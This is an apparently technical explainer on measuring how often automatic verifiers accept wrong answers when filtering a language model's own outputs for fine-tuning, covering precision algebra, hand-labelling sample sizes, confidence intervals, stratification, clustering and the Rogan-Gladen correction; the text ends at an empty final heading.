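# Estimating verifier false-positive rates before filtering self-generated training data

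## How a verifier filters a model's own outputs, and how its errors are counted

In language model development, rejection sampling means making training data from a model's own outputs. The model answers each problem many times, an automatic verifier marks each response right or wrong, and developers train the model further on the responses that passed. If the verifier rejects a right answer, the training set loses one example. If it passes a wrong answer, that answer enters the training set as a correct solution, and training makes the model more likely to produce others like it. Before training, developers can estimate how often the verifier passes wrong answers, which also helps them decide how many responses to draw per problem.

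The method is common. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it standard for training agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *MintAct* (2026) describes a model that operates phones, desktops and web browsers. One stage of its training used about 90,000 recorded task attempts, all of which had passed review by a second model.

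### One round, and then another

Each problem in the starting set comes with a stored reference answer that counts as correct. The developers choose a sampling budget N and draw N responses per problem from the model, with enough randomness that the responses differ. The verifier accepts or rejects each response. The developers discard the rejected responses and fine-tune the model on the rest, training it further so that it assigns a higher probability to those responses.

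Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran such a round on a small scale. In each synthetic problem, the model had to take a range of integers, apply some filters and transformations, and report a single number such as a count or a sum. Chaudhry drew 192 responses to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty from a four-billion-parameter model, 19,200 in all. After the filter and the removal of exact duplicates, 7,961 remained. Five problems had no correct responses. Chaudhry had classed 34 problems as hard because the model got at most one of eight trial attempts right, and these supplied only 595 of the 7,961. A separate set of 100 easy problems yielded 13,834 from the same number of draws.

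Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the training objective for this kind of loop as

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ]

where x is the problem, y the response, p_θ(y | x) the probability that the model gives to the response, and r the verdict, 1 or 0. Training pushes J up. Rejected responses contribute nothing to it. Accepted ones all have weight 1, and nothing in the formula separates a correct response from a wrong one that the verifier let through.

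Expert iteration repeats the round, using the newly trained model to produce the next batch. Singh and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 method that used tree search to find better outputs than the model could produce alone; language models use repeated sampling instead. Singh and colleagues fine-tune the original model on the newest batch each round, which preserved more ability on other tasks in their tests, whereas Chaudhry's three-round version kept training the same weights. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), which covers models for robots and other embodied agents, alternates rejection-sampling rounds with reinforcement learning, which uses the verdict as a reward and also learns from failed attempts.

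### Answer matchers and judges

An answer matcher is a rule-based program that extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Chaudhry's matcher takes the last integer on a line marked as the answer. If there is none, it takes an integer in a LaTeX box or, failing that, an integer anywhere in the response. It accepts only an exact match. Integers are easy to compare. For fractions and formulas, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists string rules, numeric tolerances and symbolic comparison as the usual tools. A crude string rule can reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". A matcher checks only the final answer, so it passes a response that reaches the right answer through a flawed argument.

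A judge is a language model that reads a problem and a response and returns a verdict. Developers can prompt an off-the-shelf model or fine-tune one, with or without a reference solution. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compares several designs. The simplest generative judge answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" serves as its score. A slower one writes out a step-by-step check first. In one of the paper's examples, a man pays for two streaming services at $10 each, less 20%, and the solution gives the total as $8 instead of $16. A verifier trained only to output a score gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a judge that wrote out its check gave it 0.0015, averaged over repeated checks. To filter responses with such scores, developers have to choose a cut-off, and a stricter one lets through fewer wrong responses but also fewer right ones.

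Some pipelines combine the two kinds in a hybrid verifier, where a judge reviews only the outputs that the matcher rejected. For code, the usual verifier is a suite of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Errors are counted the same way for all of these verifiers.

### Counting the errors

Every response is either correct or wrong, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. That gives four cells, shown here as shares of all responses in a pool.

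| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | true positive: tα | false negative: (1 − t)α | α |
| Response is wrong | false positive: ε(1 − α) | true negative: (1 − ε)(1 − α) | 1 − α |
| Total | p | 1 − p | 1 |

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- α, the correct rate: the share of generated responses that are truly correct.
- t, the recall: the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts.
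- ε, the false-positive rate: the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts.
- p, the pass rate: the share of all responses that the verifier accepts.
- π, the precision: the share of accepted responses that are correct. The remainder, 1 − π, is the false discovery rate.

Here, a response is "correct" if its final answer is right. As Gupta and Joshi point out, this definition is a choice, and a developer who also wants sound reasoning would count some right answers as errors. Of the five quantities, only p can be read from the filter's log. Measuring the other four requires knowing which responses are correct.

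The formula for precision follows from the left-hand column. Correct responses make up a share α of the pool and the verifier accepts a fraction t of them, so correct accepted responses come to tα. Wrong responses make up 1 − α, and a fraction ε of them gets through, which adds (1 − α)ε. The pass rate is the sum of the two, and precision is the correct part divided by that sum:

p = tα + (1 − α)ε

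π = tα / (tα + (1 − α)ε)

This is Bayes' theorem in filtering notation. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derive the false discovery rate the same way in *Mining or Synthesis?*, but for simplicity they assume that the verifier accepts every correct response (t = 1). Real verifiers reject some correct responses, so their precision is somewhat lower than the simplified formula gives.

For example, a verifier with t = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 might filter two pools of 10,000 responses each. The model is right 40% of the time in the first pool and 5% of the time in the second.

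| | α = 0.4 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses in the pool | 4,000 | 500 |
| Wrong responses in the pool | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| Correct and accepted | 3,600 | 450 |
| Wrong and accepted | 300 | 475 |
| Precision (π) | 92.3% | 48.6% |
| False discovery rate | 7.7% | 51.4% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but more than half of the responses it keeps from the second pool are wrong, because that pool has many more wrong responses that it could accept by mistake. Precision therefore depends on both the verifier and the pool, and precision measured on one pool is a poor guide to precision on another with a different correct rate. The same applies to easy and hard problems within a single pool.

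Rewriting the formula in odds makes the dependence plainer:

π / (1 − π) = (t / ε) × α / (1 − α)

The filter multiplies the odds that a response is correct by t/ε, here 18. Odds of 2 to 3 become 12 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become 18 to 19. With these error rates, precision drops below one half when α is below about 5.3%. On the second pool, halving ε would raise precision from 48.6% to 65.5%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 51.3%.

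Drawing more responses from the same pool doesn't change the verifier's precision. With twice as many draws from the second pool, the verifier accepts 900 correct and 950 wrong responses, the same proportion as before. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) consider a model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted solution is right converges to the verifier's precision. They define "verifier gain" as precision minus the model's unfiltered accuracy. By that measure the filter does well on both pools, with gains of 52.3 and 43.6 points. However, filtering the second pool still produces a poor training set, because it only raises the share of correct responses from 5% to nearly half.

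### The same verifier on different models

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared different models using the same verifier, the original unit tests from two benchmarks of short programming tasks. It counted a program as correct if it passed a much more extensive test suite. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often, and the failure rate fell almost linearly as a model's accuracy on a single attempt rose. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to fit the original tests. They may be right, but the formula predicts a gap in this direction even if every model's wrong programs passed the original tests at the same rate ε.

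The false-positive rate can also depend on which model wrote the responses. Lu and colleagues ran 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. Among the post-trained models, better solvers were more prone to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models of the same family, and slightly less prone to accept wrong solutions from other families. A developer who uses the model as its own judge is therefore in the unfavourable case. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so ε rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At 0.83, even perfect recall multiplies the odds that a response is correct by only 1.2. Rao and colleagues say they treat ε as a constant to keep their derivation simple. A developer filtering real data can't assume that, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates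 on the outputs of the model in training.

### Two quantities called "false-positive rate"

Papers on verifiers use "false-positive rate" for two things. Lu and colleagues, like Gupta and Joshi, use the standard statistical definition, the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts (ε). Others mean the share of accepted responses that are wrong, which is the false discovery rate. In the second pool above, ε is 5% and the false discovery rate is 51.4%, so confusing the two produces an error of about tenfold.

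Stroebl and colleagues use the phrase in the second sense when they compare models, and call 1 − ε "soundness" in an appendix. Rao and colleagues use it in both senses. Their text defines ε as the probability that a wrong response is accepted, but their table of "False-Positive Rates" reports the share of accepted responses that human experts found to be wrong, which ranged from 28% to 49% depending on how many attempts the problem had needed.

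The denominator shows which error rate was measured. If the researchers started with responses known to be wrong and counted how many the verifier accepted, they measured ε. If they started with the accepted responses and counted how many were wrong, they measured the false discovery rate. Researchers can't calculate ε from labels on accepted responses alone, because they don't know how many wrong responses the verifier rejected. Converting between ε and the false discovery rate (1 − π) also requires the pass rate (p) and the correct rate (α): ε = (1 − π)p / (1 − α).

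The word "positive" can also be misleading. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), a positive is an error that the verifier has detected. False positives therefore include any correct solution that the verifier rejected, and wrong solutions that it accepted count as false negatives.

### Why the measurement comes first

Measuring the verifier's errors before fine-tuning takes little extra work, because the developers already have the responses and the verdicts. They still need a calibration set, which is a sample of responses with both a verdict and a trusted label. The sample has to include rejected responses, because without them the developers can estimate precision but not ε or t.

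Once a model has been fine-tuned on accepted errors, deleting them from the training set does not undo their effect on the weights, so the developers have to train again. In expert iteration, the fine-tuned model also writes the next batch. Singh and colleagues restart each round's training from the original weights, but this only partly solves the problem, because the new batch still comes from a model that trained on the errors. If the verifier accepted a faulty method once, the model is now more likely to use it, and the same verifier will probably accept it again. The model's rate of correct outputs has also changed, so the first round's precision no longer applies.

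*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports a small comparison, on code, of how the quality of the kept set affects the trained model. Its developers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on different sets of 5,000 sampled solutions. Solutions verified with strong tests slightly lowered the model's first-attempt accuracy but raised its chance of success within five or ten attempts, while solutions known to be wrong did more damage. A random selection could lower first-attempt accuracy even more than the known-wrong set did, an odd result that is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison.

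*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) admitted a problem to its training set only if the problem's test suite had a false-positive rate below 5% after generated tests were added. The problem also had to keep at least five verified correct solutions and lose no more than a quarter of its original ones, which guards against tests that reject correct solutions. On 257 problems from a random sample, the extra tests reduced the mean false-positive rate from 8.27% to 2.11%. The median was only 0.60% before the tests were added, so most of the false positives came from a minority of problems with weak tests.

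## Checking a sample by hand: what to draw, how many, and how sure the result is

Checking a response by hand is slow, so developers can usually label only a few hundred responses from a pool of tens of thousands. How they draw the sample heavily affects what they learn from those labels.

### Accepted responses or wrong responses

A developer deciding whether a filtered set is clean enough to train on should have raters check a random sample of the accepted responses. The share they find wrong is a direct estimate of the false discovery rate (1 − π) for that set only.

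To compare two verifiers, or to predict precision on harder problems, the developer needs the false-positive rate ε. Nobody has a list of the wrong responses in advance. The practical route is to label one random sample of accepted responses and another of rejected ones, then combine the results using the pass rate p. If m is the share of rejected responses that raters find correct, then

ε = p(1 − π) / [ p(1 − π) + (1 − p)(1 − m) ]

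The numerator is the share of the pool that is wrong and accepted, and the denominator adds the share that is wrong and rejected. The same labels give the recall, t = pπ / [ pπ + (1 − p)m ].

A single random draw from the whole pool would also yield every rate, but most of its labels would be wasted. In the earlier example with a correct rate of 5%, the verifier accepted 9.25% of responses. A random 300 would contain about 28 accepted responses, and the standard error of the false discovery rate would be 9.5 percentage points. With all 300 labels on accepted responses, it would be 2.9 points. When the verifier is good, the problem is that accepted errors are rare. If ε were 0.5% in the pool where the model is right 40% of the time, only 30 of the 10,000 responses would be accepted errors, and 300 random labels would turn up about one.

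### Putting an interval on the count

Under Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol, every verifier error rate comes with an interval. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, based on a normal approximation. It is unreliable when errors are rare. If raters find no errors, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly implies that the verifier's error rate is known to be exactly zero.

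Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the alternatives on simulated evaluations with known true rates. At 100 data points, normal intervals with a stated confidence of 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well even on small samples. For x errors in n labels, with q = x/n and z = 1.96, it runs between

[ q + z²/2n ± z √( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

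The z² terms shift the centre away from zero and keep the width positive when x = 0. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate at which x or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Errors in 300 accepted responses | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
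|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 6 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 0.7% to 4.3% |

If a sample of n independent labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from setting (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is q, to 5% and solving for q. Zero errors in 300 accepted responses therefore bounds the false discovery rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. The table shows slightly higher limits because its two-sided intervals leave only 2.5% in the upper tail.

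Six errors in 300 give an estimate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be less than half that or more than double it. A developer who reports "98% precision" from such a sample should also report the confidence interval.

Specialists disagree about which interval to use. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact intervals because they would rather label slightly too many items than too few. They also replace the binomial distribution with the hypergeometric when the sample is more than about a tenth of the batch, since raters never inspect the same item twice. With 300 labels from several thousand accepted responses, the choice of interval or distribution doesn't change the answer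 much.

### How many labels a target needs

A developer can work backwards from the highest tolerable false discovery rate to the number of labels needed. The table gives the smallest sample that supports each bound with one-sided 95% confidence, depending on how many errors the raters find.

| Bound on the false discovery rate | No errors found | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
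| 2% | 149 | 236 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,549 |

The first column, which allows no errors, requires the fewest labels but often rejects filters that meet the bound. A filter with a true false discovery rate of 0.5%, half the 1% bound, would pass with a sample of 299 only 22% of the time. With 773 labels and three errors allowed, the same filter would pass 46% of the time.

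The developer has to choose the row and column before labelling starts. Someone who labels 299 responses, finds one error and continues to 473 gives the filter two chances to pass. A filter with a true rate of exactly 1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of the stated 5%.

The sample size needed to estimate an error rate within a given margin is roughly n = z²q(1 − q)/margin², where q is the expected error rate. For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 456. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

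*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed publications that introduced text datasets and found 64 error rates based on an inspected subset. The median subset had 200 items, and none of the publications gave a statistical reason for the size they chose. The paper recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

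### When a yes or no is enough

If the developer only has to decide whether to use a batch, acceptance sampling takes fewer inspections than estimating the batch's error rate. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then sets limits on the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one. These four numbers determine the sample size and the most errors the sample can contain for the batch to be accepted.

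The sequential version saves the most inspections. The rater checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the running count of errors is clearly low enough to accept the data or high enough to reject it. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of news text with labelled names, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an annotation error. Their strict plan, which treated an error rate of 1% as good and 3% as unacceptable, needed 92 inspections on average, against 585 for a single fixed sample and at least 803 for a confidence interval of plus or minus one percentage point. The same sequential plan needed an average of 462 inspections on IMDB, a set of film reviews whose 2.0% error rate falls between the two thresholds.

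For a verifier audit, this works best as a quick check on each new round of expert iteration. It doesn't estimate the false discovery rate, so a developer who needs that rate to choose the sampling budget still has to label a fixed sample.

### Strata and weights

Accepted errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Problems with low pass rates tend to supply more than their share, so pass rate is a convenient way to stratify the accepted set. Answer type is another. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, compared several rule-based matchers with human labels. When the most flexible matcher returned a verdict, it agreed with the human labels on 99.2% of small numbers but only 91.3% of symbolic expressions. A developer who mixes problem sets, or responses from different models, should also stratify by source.

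After labelling a random sample in each stratum, the developer weights the results by the size of the strata:

false discovery rate = Σ Wₕqₕ

Here Wₕ is stratum h's share of all accepted responses and qₕ is the share of its labelled responses that are wrong. The squared standard error is Σ Wₕ²qₕ(1 − qₕ)/nₕ, where nₕ is the number of labels in the stratum.

Hard problems supplied 7.5% of the responses in Chaudhry's filtered set, so a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 22 responses to hard problems. Suppose instead that a developer labels 150 responses to hard problems and 150 to the others, and finds 30 and 3 errors respectively (invented counts). Pooling them would overstate the error rate at 33 in 300, or 11%, because hard problems are overrepresented in the sample. The weighted estimate is 0.075 × 20% + 0.925 × 2%, or about 3.3%.

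The equal split estimates the overall rate slightly less precisely than a simple random sample, with a standard error of 1.09 points against 1.04. But the developer also learns that a fifth of the accepted responses to hard problems are wrong and may decide to drop them. The estimate of the overall rate is most precise when each stratum's sample size is proportional to Wₕ√(qₕ(1 − qₕ)). That would put about 56 of the 300 labels on hard problems and lower the standard error to 0.92 points. This allocation requires a guess at each qₕ, which a small pilot sample can supply.

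In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited the same automatic scorer twice. The scorer flagged unsupported claims in answers about invented films, cities and scientists. One audit oversampled difficult responses, and the other balanced responses across models and prompt types. Precision was 68% in the first and 87% in the second. For responses to one type of prompt, it was 63% and 97%. Auditing hard cases is a good way to find failures, but without weights it doesn't estimate the pool's error rate. Klie and colleagues give the same warning about samples picked out by an automatic error detector.

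Small strata also produce differences by chance. In Crayton's balanced audit, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt types. The highest rate came from 7 errors in 21 negatives, with a Wilson interval from 17% to 55%, and a test could not rule out that all six rates were equal. Crayton calculated that detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would take 292 negatives in each group. The reference labels in this study came from a language model, so the figures measure agreement between two automatic systems.

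### Several responses to the same problem

Every interval so far assumes that the labels are independent, but in rejection sampling they often aren't. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong, the matcher will accept every response that reaches the same wrong answer. The developer learns little more from labelling eight such responses than from labelling one, because all eight reveal the same fault.

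The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. At 0, errors are no more alike within a problem than between problems. At 1, the verifier gets all the responses to a problem right or all of them wrong. With k labels per problem, the variance of the estimated error rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Xin estimated ρ for rule-based matchers at 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56), using 24,998 groups of eight responses to mathematics problems, all from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With eight responses per problem, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so 800 labels give about as much information as 170 independent ones. Spreading the same 800 labels over more problems recovers most of the lost precision.

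| Labels per problem | Problems | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 4.71 | 170 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.59 | 309 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.53 | 523 |
| 1 | 800 | 1.00 | 800 |

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives a rough idea of how much wider the intervals become. If the 300 labels in the earlier cases had been drawn eight to a problem, they would be equivalent to about 64 independent labels. Six errors would then give a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 9.0%, and zero errors would put the upper bound on the false discovery rate at nearly 5% instead of 1%.

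The correlation of 0.53 is only a planning value. Xin computed it from matcher verdicts against stored answers, without human labels, and says that shared problem difficulty may explain part of it. Gupta and Joshi repeat this caveat. The cause doesn't matter for a pooled error rate, because correlation from any source widens the interval. The larger uncertainty is that Xin did not measure accepted errors separately, and they may cluster more or less than matcher errors in general. The correlation also varied by answer type, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run on a larger model gave 0.66 overall.

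When the pool has many thousands of problems, a random sample of 300 accepted responses will rarely include the same problem twice. With a small problem set, repeats are unavoidable. Chaudhry's filtered responses came from at most 95 problems, so 300 labels would average more than three per problem. If labels for the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, those 300 would give about as much information as 140 independent labels at best.

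Developers can also estimate the clustering from the audit itself. Clustered standard errors account for correlation between errors on the same problem, and a clustered bootstrap resamples whole problems with all their responses. Both methods need a fair number of problems and errors. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, normal intervals with clustered standard errors still did not achieve their stated coverage on small samples. When the audit has only a handful of errors, drawing one response per problem is safer than correcting for clustering afterwards.

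### When the filter keeps one response per problem

Drawing one accepted response per problem gives every problem equal weight in the audit. Most filters keep every accepted response, though, so a problem with 90 accepted responses has nine times the influence on training of a problem with 10. To estimate the training set's false discovery rate, the developer has to weight each label by the number of accepted responses to that problem.

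Some filters need the opposite correction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), a Redwood Research project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built a filter for a story generator. The generator added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt, and a classifier rejected any continuation in which a character appeared to be injured. The system drew continuations until the classifier accepted one or 100 attempts had failed. The researchers wanted to know how often the accepted continuation would still contain an injury, which they called the rejection sampling failure rate.

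The share of accepted test examples that contain an injury doesn't answer this. Excerpts that lead to many rejections appear less often among accepted examples, but in use each excerpt gets one output however many attempts it takes. If those excerpts are also the ones on which the classifier makes more mistakes, the simple share is too low. Ziegler and colleagues therefore drew 100 continuations for each excerpt x, measured the share a(x) that the classifier accepted, and gave the example a weight of 1/a(x):

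failure rate = Σ w(x)·c / Σ w(x), with w(x) = 1/a(x)

The sums run over accepted examples, and c is 1 if the continuation contains an injury and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the verifier accepts 90 of 100 responses to one problem, all correct, and 10 of 100 responses to another, five of them wrong. If the developer trains on all 100 accepted responses, 5% of the training set is wrong. If the developer keeps one accepted response per problem, the expected error rate is the average of 0% and 50%, or 25%. Weighting each accepted response by the inverse of its problem's acceptance rate (1/0.9 or 1/0.1) corrects the 5% estimate to 25%. If the developer caps the number of responses per problem to stop easy problems from dominating, the expected error rate is between 5% and 25%.

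Ziegler and colleagues had 100,033 labelled test examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. Their baseline classifier missed two of those. The estimated failure rate was 3.0 in 100,000, and a bootstrap over the excerpts gave a 95% interval from 0 to 7.0 in 100,000. They thought this interval was probably too narrow, because a bootstrap can only redraw examples already in the sample, and with so few failures, the sample had probably missed some rare failures with high weights. The weights ran from 1 to 100, so one more failure on a high-weight excerpt could have made the estimate several times larger.

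The interval looks narrow even without weights. The baseline classifier accepted roughly 72,700 examples, and an exact interval for 2 errors in 72,700 extends to about 10 in 100,000. The bootstrap's lower limit of zero is also impossible, because two failures had occurred.

### What the raters see and how they disagree

Raters who know that the verifier accepted a response may search less carefully for mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues did not tell their raters where a text came from, and Crayton withheld the automatic labels. If the sample contains only accepted responses, raters will soon work out the verdict even when it is hidden. Mixing in the rejected responses drawn for estimating ε, in random order, prevents this.

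Showing raters the reference answer saves time, but a rater who trusts it will approve a response that matches a wrong reference, repeating the matcher's error. To avoid this, raters can solve the problem or check the argument first, and see the reference only after committing to a label.

A second rater helps expose careless labels and unclear rules. Two people labelled every example in Ziegler and colleagues' test set, and a more trusted auditor settled the 391 disagreements. These made up 0.39% of the examples, but they outnumbered the failures that any one of the classifiers let through by more than a hundred to one. When error rates are this low, the result depends on how well the auditor judges a few hundred doubtful cases. Raters disagreed on 10.2% of the examples that people had written to fool the classifier.

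Raw agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. Two raters who each mark a random 2% of responses as wrong, without reading them, will agree on about 96% of the sample. Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. It equals (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For these two raters, κ would be about zero.

High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since two raters can share a mistaken convention. Xin's two annotators agreed on all 200 responses they both labelled. Xin calls this agreement higher than expected for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the labelling with a blinded protocol.

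The TACRED dataset, which labels relations between people and organisations in text, shows how far off a small audit can be. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but a later team inspected every item and found 23.9%. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych cite the case to show the importance of large enough samples. However, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because 20 errors in 300 give a Wilson interval of 4.4% to 10.1%. The two teams probably applied different standards, in which case a larger sample would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong figure.

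Rater error also tends to raise the estimate when most accepted responses are correct. Suppose 6 of 300 accepted responses are wrong, and a rater catches 90% of wrong responses but also marks 2% of correct ones as wrong. On average, the rater will flag about 5.4 wrong responses and 5.9 correct ones, giving an estimated rate of 3.8% instead of 2%. A developer who knows the rater's error rates can correct for this with a formula, but it is better to have a second expert re-examine all of the roughly 11 flagged responses and remove the false alarms.

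That check does not address errors the rater missed. To measure those, the developer can insert responses known to be wrong and count how many the rater catches. Annotation projects call these control instances, though only 9% of the publications with human annotators in the 2023 review reported using them. If a rater catches 70% of them, finding no errors in 300 accepted responses puts the upper bound on the false discovery rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. This assumes the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the ones the verifier accepts. Easier errors would inflate the catch rate, so the best control instances are errors the verifier accepted in earlier audits.

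## Carrying a small labelled sample over to a large pool

A hand-checked sample describes the pool it came from, but developers often want to use it on another pool, such as a larger problem set or the next round of expert iteration, for which they have thousands of verifier verdicts and no labels. The filter's log gives the new pool's pass rate p. If the false-positive rate ε and the recall t are the same as in the old pool, developers can calculate the new pool's correct rate and precision from p, ε and t.

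### Which rates can transfer

Precision changes with the pool's correct rate, as the earlier example with two pools showed. The rates ε and t can stay the same, because ε is measured only on wrong responses and t only on correct ones, so neither depends on how many of each the pool contains.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with a recall t of 0.9 and a false-positive rate ε of 0.3. The target pool was 50% correct, while the labelled calibration pool ranged from 25% to 75% correct. A correction that used only ε and t stayed unbiased across that range, while methods that reused the calibration pool's precision or average error were biased.

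Whether the false-positive rate ε carries over still depends on the kinds of wrong responses in the new pool. Suppose a judge accepts 2% of careless errors and 20% of plausible ones. If one in six wrong responses is plausible, ε is 5%. If a different model generates the new pool and one in three of its wrong responses is plausible, ε is 8% with the same judge.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. It rearranges the equation for the pass rate:

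p = tα + (1 − α)ε

p − ε = α(t − ε)

α = (p − ε) / (t − ε)

Precision then follows as π = tα/p.

If a verifier with t = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 accepts 13% of a new pool, the fraction of the pool that is correct is 0.08/0.85, or about 9.4%. Precision is then 0.9 × 0.094/0.13, or about 65%. The table shows how these results change if the new pool's true ε is not 0.05.

| True ε | Correct rate (α) | Precision (π) |
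|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 9.4% | 65% |
| 0.08 | 6.1% | 42% |
| 0.11 | 2.5% | 18% |
| 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | −2.7% | impossible |

Near ε = 0.05, an error of one percentage point in ε changes the precision estimate by about 7 points, while the same error in t changes it by only 0.04 points.

The estimate is this sensitive because p is close to ε. The verifier would pass nearly 5% of the pool even if every response were wrong, so only the remaining 8 points are evidence of correct responses. If the assumed ε exceeds p, the formula gives a negative correct rate. Either the calibration sample overstated ε by chance, or the verifier now accepts a smaller share of wrong responses than before.

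The correction also becomes unstable when t − ε, known as Youden's J, is small. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured a judge that accepted about 75% of one model's correct answers to biology questions and 65% of its wrong ones. With that judge, the pass rate rises only from about 65% to 75% as the correct rate goes from 0 to 100%, so a one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimated correct rate by about 10 points.

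### Intervals and the division of labels

The uncertainty in α comes from the new pool's pass rate and from both calibration rates. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for the variance:

Var(α) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·ε(1 − ε)/m₀ + α²·t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − ε)²

Here n is the number of new responses, m₀ the number of wrong responses in the calibration set and m₁ the number of correct ones. The formula treats responses as independent, so clustering by problem widens the interval further. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count to improve the interval on small samples.

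They tested the interval on the judge with t = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, using 1,000 unlabelled responses and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 correct rates, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few correct rates. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the corrected intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

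Dividing the labels unequally between correct and wrong responses can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues label a pilot of about ten responses of each type, estimate the two error rates, and then aim for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √( ε / (1 − t) )

In the example with a pass rate of 13%, the ratio is 4.7, so 300 labels would cover about 248 wrong responses and 52 correct ones. With 10,000 new responses, this split lowers the standard error of the correct rate to 1.6 points, from 2.0 under an equal split. The rule minimises uncertainty about α. A developer who cares only about precision should put an even larger share of the labels on wrong responses, because t hardly affects precision.

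Before labelling, developers don't know which responses are wrong, so they can only approximate this split. Sampling hard problems yields more wrong responses, but the verifier may accept errors on those problems at a different rate than errors on easier ones.

Even with the better split, the calculated precision of 65% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Labelling just 22 accepted responses from the new pool would give the same standard error without any assumption about ε. The old labels are more informative when the pass rate is well above ε. For the earlier pool, with a correct rate of 40% and a pass rate of 39%, the same 300 old labels are as informative as about 140 fresh ones. Reusing old labels makes sense when fresh labelling is slow, but a few dozen fresh labels are often the better choice.

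Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the correct rate. If a judge's recall equals its true-negative rate (1 − ε), both must be at least 85% for a corrected estimate to beat one from the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Small calibration sets make corrected estimates less certain. Crayton compared how often models made unsupported claims under two types of prompt, and used 48 labelled responses per type to correct the difference. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to support a conclusion.

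### Prediction-powered inference

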